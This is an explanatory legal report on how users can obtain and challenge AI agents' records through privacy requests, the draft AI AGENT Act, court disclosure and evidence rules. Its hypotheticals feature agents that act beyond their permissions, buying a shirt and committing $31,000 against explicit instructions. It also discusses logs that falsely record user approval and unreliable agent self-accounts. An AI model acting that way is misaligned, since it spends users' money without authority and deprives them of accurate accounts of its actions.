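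Californians have weaker remedies than Europeans if a business refuses an access request. They can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general, but they can't sue a business merely for failing to provide access. The state's privacy law also has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to make a company keep data for a legal claim.

### What the AI AGENT Act would add

The AI AGENT Act would give Americans a specific right to their agents' records. Senator Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

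The Office of Senator Mark Warner's June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would require agents to keep "real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and make them available to the user on request. Providers could not use their terms of service to remove this duty. The draft sets no deadline for answering a request and no minimum period for keeping the records. It leaves technical standards for "auditable records" to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and detailed rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

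The duty covers only "custodial user agents", which users have expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the US in at least one month of the past year. If the shirt came from a small shop, the Act might not apply. People who run such an agent for themselves count as its provider, so they would have to register with the FTC and keep records for their own benefit.

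Whether the bill covers an agent may also depend on how the agent enters the shop. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill has agents enter platforms through a separate "door" and doesn't address agents that control a browser and act as the user. A provider could argue that the shirt buyer's agent, which works in a browser, isn't the kind the bill describes. Congress should clarify whether such agents are covered before passing the bill.

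A user whose agent was covered would get a list of actions, which might show that the agent opened a product page, put a shirt in the basket and pressed "buy". The draft doesn't require the record to include the user's instruction, what the page looked like or why the agent acted. Biometric Update expects the proposal to require "an auditable chain of responsibility" in practice. That reading is generous because the draft puts the duty on the agent alone.

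The draft also has an exception for records that the user has told the agent to delete. This protects the user's privacy, but someone who deletes old chats before noticing the charge could lose the right to demand the records. It is unclear whether deleting a chat also counts as an instruction to delete the action log. If it does, the provider could refuse to provide a copy it still holds for security reasons. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company that still has the data normally has to provide it.

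### Who would enforce it, and what changed between June and July

Under the draft AI AGENT Act, users could complain to the FTC, which could fine a provider, counting each affected user as a separate violation, and remove it from the FTC's register of approved agents. The draft doesn't give users a right to sue. This omission was presumably deliberate, since another bill in Warner's package gives that right to survivors of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

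The bill Warner introduced seems to differ little from the draft. According to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), it is 25 pages long, like the draft, and refers to the same other laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill matches the draft's main duties, but describes the records as "auditable", a word the draft uses only in its instructions on technical standards. Warner's July summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), leaves out the records duty and says more generally that agents must act transparently.

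### Objections to the bill

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, objects that reliable records of why an agent acted don't yet exist, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. This is a good objection to a duty to explain, but the draft would require only records of actions, and a provider can log a click without knowing why the model made it. Goodman also accepts that a law can require more than companies can currently do if a capable regulator pushes them to improve.

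Goodman is less sure that the FTC would be that regulator. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, which leaves the FTC more exposed to political pressure. Since users couldn't sue, the records duty would depend on the FTC's willingness to enforce it.

The bill would also do little for users once they have their records. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. It would forbid agents to act against a user's directions, so the shirt order would be a violation, but the buyer would still need some other law to get the money back. The draft would set up a working group on harm from agents' mistakes, fraud and misuse, but the group's stated task is to protect businesses and the government, with no mention of consumers.

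Certification could make a complaint harder to win. If an independent body had certified the agent, the FTC would apply a rebuttable presumption that it had met its duties, including record-keeping. A user would have a good rebuttal if the log were blank, but might not if it were complete but wrong.

### A model request for the shirt order

The buyer will get further by asking for particular records than by asking for "all my data". A request under the GDPR could begin like this:

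> On 2 December 2026 your agent ordered a shirt through my account, although I had told it not to buy. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, please send me the records listed below, from my first message about the shirt until today. I need them for a legal claim, so under Article 18 I also ask you to keep them until it is settled. If you withhold anything, please tell me what and why.

In the UK, the buyer would cite the same articles of the UK GDPR. A Californian would cite section 1798.110 of the state's Civil Code. The sentence about keeping the records would then be only a request, but it is still worth including because it shows that the provider knew about the dispute.

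If the provider received the request on 7 December 2026, it would have to answer by 7 January 2027 in the EU or the UK and by 21 January in California. An extension could delay the answer until early March in all three. The table gives the probable results, assuming the provider still has the records.

| The buyer asks for | EU and UK | California | What the provider would probably withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
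| All messages between me and the agent about the shirt, with times | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Every tool call for this task, with its details and result | Yes, for the most part | Probably | Security details and other people's data |
| Screenshots and page content from the shop | Yes, if they show the buyer's account or explain the log | Probably, if linked to the buyer | Other people's data |
| Every approval recorded for this order, and my permission settings at the time | Yes | Yes | Little |
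| Saved notes about me that the agent could use that day | Yes | Yes, including inferences | How the system produces the notes |
| The reasoning trace before the order | Some of it, after an argument | Uncertain | Most of it, as a trade secret |
| The model version and system instructions | Perhaps the version, as context for the log | Probably neither | The instructions |
| The companies that received my data for this task | Their names, usually | Only the types of company | In California, the names |
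| An explanation of why the agent placed the order | Only if the order counts as a significant automated decision | No | Any explanation beyond a general description of the product |

The EU's AI Act would add nothing to this list. If the AI AGENT Act became law and covered the purchase, Americans outside California could get the list of actions, though the June draft sets no deadline for providing it.

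A full answer to the first four items would show the instruction, the click that placed the order and whether the buyer had approved it. The buyer might still not know whether a malicious page or a model error caused the purchase, because that evidence is mostly in the items the provider is most likely to refuse.

The buyer should also ask the shop for the order record and for the network address and browser name that its server logged at checkout, to compare with the provider's log. The shop has no reason to protect the provider and may answer first.

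## How far can a court make the provider hand over its records?

A court can order a provider to produce much more than a privacy request would get, including its hidden instructions and its employees' testimony. American courts go furthest, but disclosure there (called discovery) costs far too much for a dispute over a $30 shirt. More realistically, suppose a user's agent agreed to a deal like the Davos sponsorship against instructions, and the user paid $31,000 and is now suing the provider.

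This section describes the federal courts' rules. A contract claim for $31,000 would usually go to a state court, because federal courts hear such claims between citizens of different states only when more than $75,000 is at stake. But most states have similar rules, and consumers can bring claims under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in federal court whatever the amount.

### How American disclosure works

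The claim must first survive a motion to dismiss. Under two Supreme Court decisions, *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the complaint must state facts that make the claim plausible, and judges often pause disclosure until they rule on the motion. The sponsorship user can attach the instruction from the chat and the contract the agent accepted. These should be enough to show what happened, though the provider may still argue that its terms rule out the claim.

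People with no such documents must rely on what they can observe from outside. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday over its tools for screening job applicants, received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. The court found that the speed and pattern of the rejections made automated screening plausible, and let the main discrimination claims proceed.

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then lets each side demand information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the importance of the issues, the amount at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence matters, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. The sponsorship user has a strong case for the log of one task, since only the provider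 has it and finding it should take little work. A search through millions of other users' tasks would be hard to justify in a dispute over $31,000.

The user requests the records in writing under Rule 34, and the provider normally has 30 days to produce them or object. The rule covers records in the provider's "possession, custody, or control". If the provider rents its model from another company and has a contractual right to that company's copy of the exchange, the provider may be considered to control that copy. ComplexDiscovery raises for debate the idea that a company is presumed to control the agent logs its vendor holds unless the company proves otherwise. But American courts generally expect the person requesting the records to show control, which is difficult without seeing the contract.

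The user can also send written questions and require the provider to choose a witness to speak for it under oath. If the provider refuses, the user can ask the judge to order it to comply.

To get records from companies outside the lawsuit, such as the model developer or the counterparty, the user needs a subpoena under Rule 45. Courts protect these companies more than the parties to the lawsuit, especially from large expenses. The Stored Communications Act may also stop some of them from releasing the contents of messages in response to a civil subpoena. Courts have not settled how far that law covers AI chats, but users can consent to the release of their own.

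Each company may still tell the user that another one has the records. In the Workday case, the company said data on how applicants fared belonged to the employers. The employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, whose servers held it.

Trade secrets rarely justify withholding everything in a civil case, because a judge can issue a protective order that, for example, lets only the user's lawyers and expert see the provider's system instructions. Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, is harder to overcome. Workday claimed it for internal audits that its lawyers had directed. *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says* (Konnath, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge set aside an order that would have made OpenAI's in-house lawyers share their messages about deleted training datasets.

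### Europe, small claims and arbitration

Courts in continental Europe usually order much less disclosure. In Germany, a court can order a party to produce a document that one side has referred to, but claimants can't demand whole categories of records in the hope of finding something useful. The sponsorship user could therefore ask for the action log of a particular task, but not for "all documents about unauthorised deals". French judges can order steps to secure evidence before a lawsuit starts if the claimant has a legitimate reason. The EU's new Product Liability Directive adds disclosure rules for some claims about defective products.

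England is closer to the American system, since parties to larger claims often have to disclose documents that harm their own case. Someone suing in Europe may also be able to use section 1782, a US law that lets a federal court order a company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, though the judge can refuse.

Small-claims courts are cheaper and simpler, but they offer little disclosure. On England's small claims track, which generally handles claims up to £10,000, each side usually sends only the documents it plans to rely on, so a provider could leave out a damaging log unless the judge asked for it. In California, where individuals can claim up to $12,500, the parties can't use ordinary discovery but can subpoena documents for the hearing. The shirt buyer would do best to make a privacy request first and bring the provider's response to court.

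Many American consumer contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge. OpenAI's American terms do this for most disputes, but new users can opt out within 30 days, and claims can still go to small-claims court. The American Arbitration Association's consumer rules let the arbitrator order the exchange of specific documents, but allow further exchange of information only if a fair hearing requires it. Arbitrators also have less power over outside companies. They can summon such a company to a hearing with its documents, but several federal appeals courts have held that they can't make it hand the documents over beforehand.

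This saves both sides money but hurts users more, because a user who can't get the log may have no case, while the provider can read the log at any time.

### How companies resist

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines disputes over access to evidence about AI and older automated systems. The researchers started with cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, then followed citations and used AI search tools to find hard-to-locate rulings in court files. Their table has 13 entries, some covering several lawsuits, on subjects from unemployment benefits to copyright. Because the researchers chose cases that involved disputes over evidence, the table shows how companies resist disclosure but not how often they succeed.

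A company may dispute the request itself by saying that a general description of its system is enough, that its own tests already prove the system works, or that a person made the real decision. It may also object that producing the evidence would expose trade secrets, invade other people's privacy, or take too much work. An agent provider could use any of these arguments. For example, it might say that its help pages explain how the agent asks for approval, or that the user made the real decision by giving the agent broad permission.

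Estimates of the work needed to produce records deserve particular suspicion. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, and for nearly two years it did so without any human involvement. State auditors later reviewed more than 22,000 of the system's findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. When people sued, the state agency estimated that having lawyers review contractors' emails would cost $1.5 million. It also proposed to copy claimants' records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning it. Lawyers seeking the records said that a single database query would be enough. The court rejected the cost as a reason to withhold the evidence.

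The arguments can put a claimant in what Cen and colleagues describe as a "Catch-22". The sponsorship user asks for the reasoning trace to show that the agent ignored a spending limit. The provider objects that the user has no evidence that the trace would show this, but the user would need the trace to answer the objection. The researchers call the result the "privatization of proof", because a private company controls the evidence that the claimant needs to justify the request.

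One paper lists seven things that companies usually have more of than the people challenging them: access to the model, its data, internal documentation, logs of its use, expertise, computing power, and the infrastructure for running tests. In a dispute over one action by an agent, the logs matter most. Even getting the records may not be enough. When teachers in Houston challenged software that scored their performance, their expert saw far more of its code than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores because each one depended on data about other teachers and students.

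Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a provider that refuses to release its model could let an expert test it on the provider's computers. This is a useful way to settle many disputes.

### The TrueAllele cases

TrueAllele is a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Defendants in criminal trials have repeatedly asked for its source code to look for mistakes, and its maker, Cybergenetics, has refused, saying the code is a trade secret. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over the code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

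The legal test for scientific evidence seems to have made little difference to whether courts ordered disclosure. Courts that asked whether scientists generally accepted the method refused disclosure in 12 of 13 cases. Three state courts also refused it under the *Daubert* standard, which considers whether a method can be tested, but the one federal court in the group ordered disclosure under that standard.

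*State v. Pickett* (2021) is one of the three cases that had the opposite outcome. Cybergenetics offered to let the defence inspect the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million penalty for breaking the agreement. A New Jersey appeals court found these terms too burdensome to allow a meaningful review and ordered the company to produce the code under a protective order.

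The court noted that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies. It also pointed to FST, a similar DNA program. An independent review of FST's source code had found that the program silently left out some of the DNA data, a serious flaw that no earlier validation study had revealed.

The refusals are less relevant to agents than they appear from the numbers, because the defendants wanted the core code of a company's product, and in most of these cases the company was not a party. The sponsorship user wants a record of their own task, which would be little use to a competitor. A court might treat the provider's system instructions more like source code. *Pickett* also gives the user a good response if the provider offers its own test results instead of the log, because a high average score doesn't show what happened in one case.

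### The three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could use to decide how much a company must disclose. It draws on existing rules, but no court has to adopt it.

The judge first compares what information each side already has access to. The test ends there if the person requesting the records could prove the claim without more access, or couldn't prove it even with everything the provider has.

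Next, the judge works out the least access needed to "reproduce the elements" of the claim, which serves as a baseline. The request passes if:

benefit of the request ÷ risk of the request ≥ benefit of the baseline ÷ risk of the baseline

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is what the company might lose from disclosure, taking into account how likely the loss is.

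If the request passes, the company can still offer a substitute, such as supervised testing or a neutral expert. The substitute must be just as useful for proving the claim and have at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. The company can also offer to accept an adverse inference instead of disclosing the records.

The table applies the second step to the sponsorship user, with invented figures.

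| Request | Benefit | Risk | Benefit ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log of the task (the baseline) | $10,000 | $500 | 20 |
| The log, reasoning trace and system instructions | $30,000 | $5,000 | 6 |

The larger request fails even though its benefit is six times its risk, because the baseline has a higher ratio of benefit to risk. The user would have to argue that the trace and instructions belong in the baseline, so the parties would mostly dispute what the baseline includes.

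Reproducing a claim also works better for some systems than for others. An expert can test whether hiring software discriminates by submitting pairs of similar applications. But no test can recreate one past negotiation with a Swiss businessman, so it is hard to estimate what replacing the log would cost the user. The baseline should therefore include the original record.

A provider could benefit from keeping too few records, because the test ends at the first step if the log wouldn't prove the claim. But a judge can't know what the log would prove without knowing what it contains, so the provider should at least have to list the records it has before the judge decides.

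The adverse-inference option works well for agents. A provider that wanted to keep its system instructions secret could let the court assume that the provider had instructed the agent to close deals without asking. The rest of the test is too elaborate for a $31,000 claim, since experts could easily charge more than that to estimate the benefits and risks. It would be simpler for courts to order the full log of the disputed task in every case that survives dismissal, and to hear arguments only about other records.

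### What happened to ChatGPT's logs

The largest dispute over AI records so far concerns chats rather than agents. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models and for reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers, and other publishers have similar claims. The publishers wanted users' chats to see how often ChatGPT had repeated their work.

The publishers learned in November 2024 that OpenAI had not been preserving all of those logs. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this would break its promises to users and conflict with privacy laws. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, according to Cen and colleagues. The parties later agreed to end the general duty from 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what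 it had already saved and continue to preserve logs connected with the publishers' websites.

The parties then disputed how much OpenAI had to produce. Wang ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate and that Wang had given too little weight to users' privacy. The company wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' work.

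The publishers pointed to another copyright case, in which Anthropic had offered five million pairs of prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI (2025) replied that the judge in that case never had to decide whether it was appropriate to hand over records wholesale.

Wang rejected OpenAI's proposal, partly because chats without the publishers' work could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. She thought privacy was sufficiently protected because the sample was a tiny part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the chats could be used, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Stein upheld the decision in January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in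 copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs in March.

The sponsorship user can answer the privacy objection much more easily, because the log is about the user's own task. The rulings could also help a large group of users sue together, since a sample of other people's tasks might show how often an agent ignored instructions.

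But few users could afford such a fight. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. News Plaintiffs (2026) count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats or compressed them so they couldn't be searched, and kept deleting logs after the preservation order. They also say that OpenAI hid that it could search its data until a company witness testified a second time in April 2026.

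OpenAI disputes this. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), the company says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on disclosure and calls the motion an attempt by the news outlets to avoid proving their case. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Claimants can sometimes find records that the company says it doesn't have. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who was with her.

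Within minutes of the crash, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted the local copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it could not find the data. Their expert then recovered the deleted copy from the car's Autopilot computer, along with evidence that Tesla's servers had received the upload. Tesla later found its own copy and said it had made a mistake and had not deliberately hidden anything.

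The data helped show what the car had detected before the crash. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

The plaintiffs succeeded partly because investigators had kept the car's computer. A user whose agent ran in a cloud browser has no comparable device to examine. If the agent worked in a browser on the user's laptop, an expert might find page files or browsing history, so the user should avoid clearing the history or replacing the machine.

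### When a company must keep evidence

In American courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit. A provider that receives a letter describing the disputed task and threatening legal action should therefore suspend any automatic deletion of its log. The duty also applies to the user, so a user who plans to sue should not delete the chat.

Courts have long held missing evidence against the party responsible for its absence. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. When the goldsmith failed to produce them at trial, the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality.

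Federal Rule 37(e) is stricter about electronic records. It applies only if a party lost information it should have kept for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order only measures that repair the harm. For example, the judge could stop the provider from using the surviving part of a log or let the jury hear how the rest was lost.

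A court can presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or tell the jury that it may do so, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. Gross carelessness is not enough. Intent can also justify deciding the whole case against that party. Suppose the provider received the sponsorship user's letter, but nobody told the engineers and the log was deleted on schedule 30 days later. The user could get measures to repair the harm, but probably not a presumption that the log was unfavourable to the provider.

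The publishers invoke both parts of Rule 37(e) in their motion against OpenAI. They ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that complete logs would have shown substantial copying of their work. The second request is much harder to win under the rule because the publishers have to prove intent, though they also rely on OpenAI's alleged disobedience of court orders.

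### What a provider risks by keeping few logs

A provider that routinely deletes logs before it has reason to expect a lawsuit usually breaks no duty under Rule 37(e). Courts elsewhere can also tolerate routine deletion. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a couple challenged the refusal of their visas and asked for the spreadsheets that had shown their details to the immigration officer. The government deleted such spreadsheets every day. The court said this "may not reflect best practice" but did not order the government to change it.

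The rules therefore give providers some reason to keep fewer records. ComplexDiscovery's model essay on agent logs argues that the people who set retention periods have often been briefed on the cost of disclosure, and that a shorter period leaves a company with fewer records to produce. Providers also have innocent reasons for keeping records only briefly, so a short retention period alone doesn't prove bad intent.

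If dozens of users complain that a provider's agent signs contracts without permission, the provider should expect lawsuits over that fault and preserve the relevant logs, including those of users who haven't complained yet. A user could ask for the provider's complaint records to show when it should have started preserving the logs.

A provider that keeps few logs can also lose a case it would otherwise have won. The sponsorship user has a chat in which they told the agent not to commit any money, and a contract that the agent accepted an hour later. If the user in fact approved the deal in a separate window but the provider has no record of it, the judge or jury may believe the user without needing to draw an adverse inference. And if a malicious page caused the agent to sign, a provider that didn't keep a copy of the page will struggle to recover its loss from whoever wrote it.

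## Can the provider's records be trusted as evidence?

Suppose the provider hands over its full log of the shirt order, and one line reads "14:02 user approved purchase". The buyer is certain they approved nothing, but they can't inspect the software that wrote the line. A court in England and Wales would start by presuming the software had worked properly.

### The English presumption that computers work

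In criminal trials, English law used to require anyone relying on a statement in a computer-produced document to show that the computer was reliable. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, they had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think that misuse of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.

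In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or came from someone typing in wrong data. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, considered the requirements "far too strict", according to Computer Weekly, and wanted courts to presume that machines were in working order. Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 Act, with effect from 2000.

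Since then, courts have applied a rebuttable presumption that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if someone shows the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it worked. Showing a possible fault is much easier for a party who has the fault reports than for one who has only a printout.

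### What the Horizon cases revealed

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in 1999. When a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from this faulty system, according to the Law Gazette.

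One of them was Seema Misra, whom the Post Office accused of taking about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. At her trial in 2010, her lawyers sought more records about Horizon, and their expert could only suggest faults that might explain the shortfall. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

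By then, 555 subpostmasters had sued the Post Office in *Bates v Post Office*. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing, partly by arguing that it did not control the log. Fujitsu's staff could also remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts, sometimes making them look like the subpostmaster's own. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible.

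A subpostmaster on trial could hardly have proved either point without Fujitsu's records. Even for the 555 claimants, doing so was so expensive that legal and funding costs took most of their £57.75 million settlement.

People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Elkington's *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* examines how the repeal of section 69 made the convictions possible and whether Parliament should restore it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and argues that the presumption was questionable from the start. It also says that the courts' administration covered up an IT bug that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it appear lost. DIGIT reported that the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption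 would protect against a party that misleads the court.

The government has a point, because section 69 was easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. Years after section 69 was repealed, Fujitsu's staff were still signing statements, in much the same words as the section, that Horizon had been operating properly. But a presumption also determines who has to ask for the fault reports, and people who have never seen a system's records rarely know what to ask for.

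### Attempts to change the presumption

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption that computers work correctly between January and April 2025. It proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, and exclude evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. An agent's log would contain both kinds. It would capture the buyer's message, but an entry such as "user approved purchase" might be the software's interpretation of a click or an ambiguous reply.

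In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a clause that would have abolished the presumption. According to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Keen, for the opposition, complained that the government had had long enough to decide. Lord Arbuthnot believed, after meeting the minister, that she preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the clause.

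Arbuthnot also summarised a letter from the minister about other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot said that none of these countries' criminal courts had stopped functioning.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the English rules, was more worried. Its *Minutes* (2026) show that in May it discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case, that a computer had worked. It approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft rules belonged.

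The committee's worry is understandable, since almost every trial now involves a computer record. A better compromise might be to require the party relying on software to produce the records that could cast doubt on it. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, lists error reports, records of updates, transaction logs and details of remote access. An agent provider could supply much the same records, with the model version in place of software updates.

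All of this concerns criminal trials, but the presumption also applies in civil cases, as Baroness Kidron noted in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. During the March debate, a peer asked whether the civil rules would change too. Until they do, the shirt buyer has to give the judge some reason to doubt the log. If the shop's server received the order at 13:58, four minutes before the logged approval, that would probably be enough.

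A court should apply the presumption that a computer worked properly only to the software that keeps the log. A model that ignores "do not buy it" may be running exactly as its developer built it, so the presumption does not help establish whether the agent followed the instruction.

### How American courts admit machine records

In US federal courts, whoever offers a record must first produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim it is, under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. One way to do this for machine output, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process that produced it and show that the process gives accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person do this in a written certificate, so the provider might not need to send an engineer to court. The provider must tell the user in advance and give them a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

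This is a low bar, and a jury may still disbelieve a log that passes it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule confuses whether a record is authentic with whether it is reliable. For example, a genuine printout from a faulty system is authentic but may be unreliable. However, an October 2025 memo to the rule-makers warned that abolishing the rule could create problems for simple machine evidence.

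The rule against hearsay rarely excludes an automatic log. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, and courts generally hold that only people can make such statements. The buyer's instruction, "do not buy it", isn't hearsay either, because it is a command and asserts nothing.

These rules have a gap when an opinion comes from a machine. Suppose the provider asks a model to analyze the log, and the output attributes the order to a malicious web page. If an expert witness relied on that output, Rule 702 would require reliable methods. If the provider instead called an employee who had only typed the prompt, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) considers it unclear whether Rule 702 would apply.

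In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707. The version published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if those standards would have applied to a human witness giving the same evidence. It exempted simple scientific instruments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, December 2025).

The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some saw no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts. In May 2026 the committee recommended no action for now and revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and require notice to the other side. The revised draft also ordinarily requires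 an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

The revised rule would cover the model's opinion about the malicious page, but probably not an entry like "Agent pressed 'Place order'", because a person who reported a click wouldn't need to be an expert. So even if the rule were in force, most of an action log would be admitted under the older rules.

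The rule may never take effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes treating statements by AI as hearsay, which would exclude them unless an exception applied (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Even so, Bellin's approach suits agents well. It would make a court hesitate to accept an agent's claim that "the user approved this", because agents' accounts of their own conduct can be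 unreliable. It might also make an agent's confession harder for a user to rely on, unless the court treated the agent's words as the provider's own.

The rule-makers are also considering one proposal on forged evidence. If a party made an initial showing that AI had fabricated an item, the party offering it would have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. This could affect the buyer, because a screenshot of the chat is easy to fake. If the provider challenged the screenshot, it would be reasonable to ask the provider for its own copy of the conversation.

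Small-claims judges and arbitrators mostly don't apply these rules strictly, so in a dispute over a $30 shirt they would admit the log without much argument. They would still have to decide how much of it to believe.

### How a log can reveal tampering

A record can be reliable in at least four senses. It is unaltered if nobody has changed it since it was written, complete if it contains every relevant event, true if the events it describes happened, and intelligible if the people deciding the dispute can understand it. Horizon's records could be unaltered and still false, because the system stored transactions that no subpostmaster had made.

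Most of the available technology addresses the first property. A tamper-evident log usually relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's code from the entry's text together with the code of the entry before it:

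code 1 = hash(entry 1)

code 2 = hash(code 1 + entry 2)

code 3 = hash(code 2 + entry 3)

The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Code of the previous entry | Its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:40 User: "Find a shirt for under $30, but do not buy it" | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 13:58 Agent pressed "Place order" | 7c1e | a942 |
| 3 | 13:59 Agent told the user: "I found a shirt" | a942 | 03fb |

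If someone changes entry 2 to "Agent saved the shirt for later", the entry's code becomes, say, e5d0. Entry 3 still contains a942, so anyone who checks the chain finds the mismatch. To hide the change, the person would have to put e5d0 into entry 3, which would change entry 3's own code from 03fb.

A provider that holds the whole log can alter it and recalculate every code in a moment, however long the chain is, and the new version will pass every check. The change can be detected only if someone else has kept the old final code, 03fb.

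If the logging software never recorded the click, the chain has only two entries, the instruction and the agent's message, and the message contains 7c1e as the previous code. The chain is intact, but nothing in the log shows that the agent placed an order. A false entry, such as an approval that never happened, would also pass every check.

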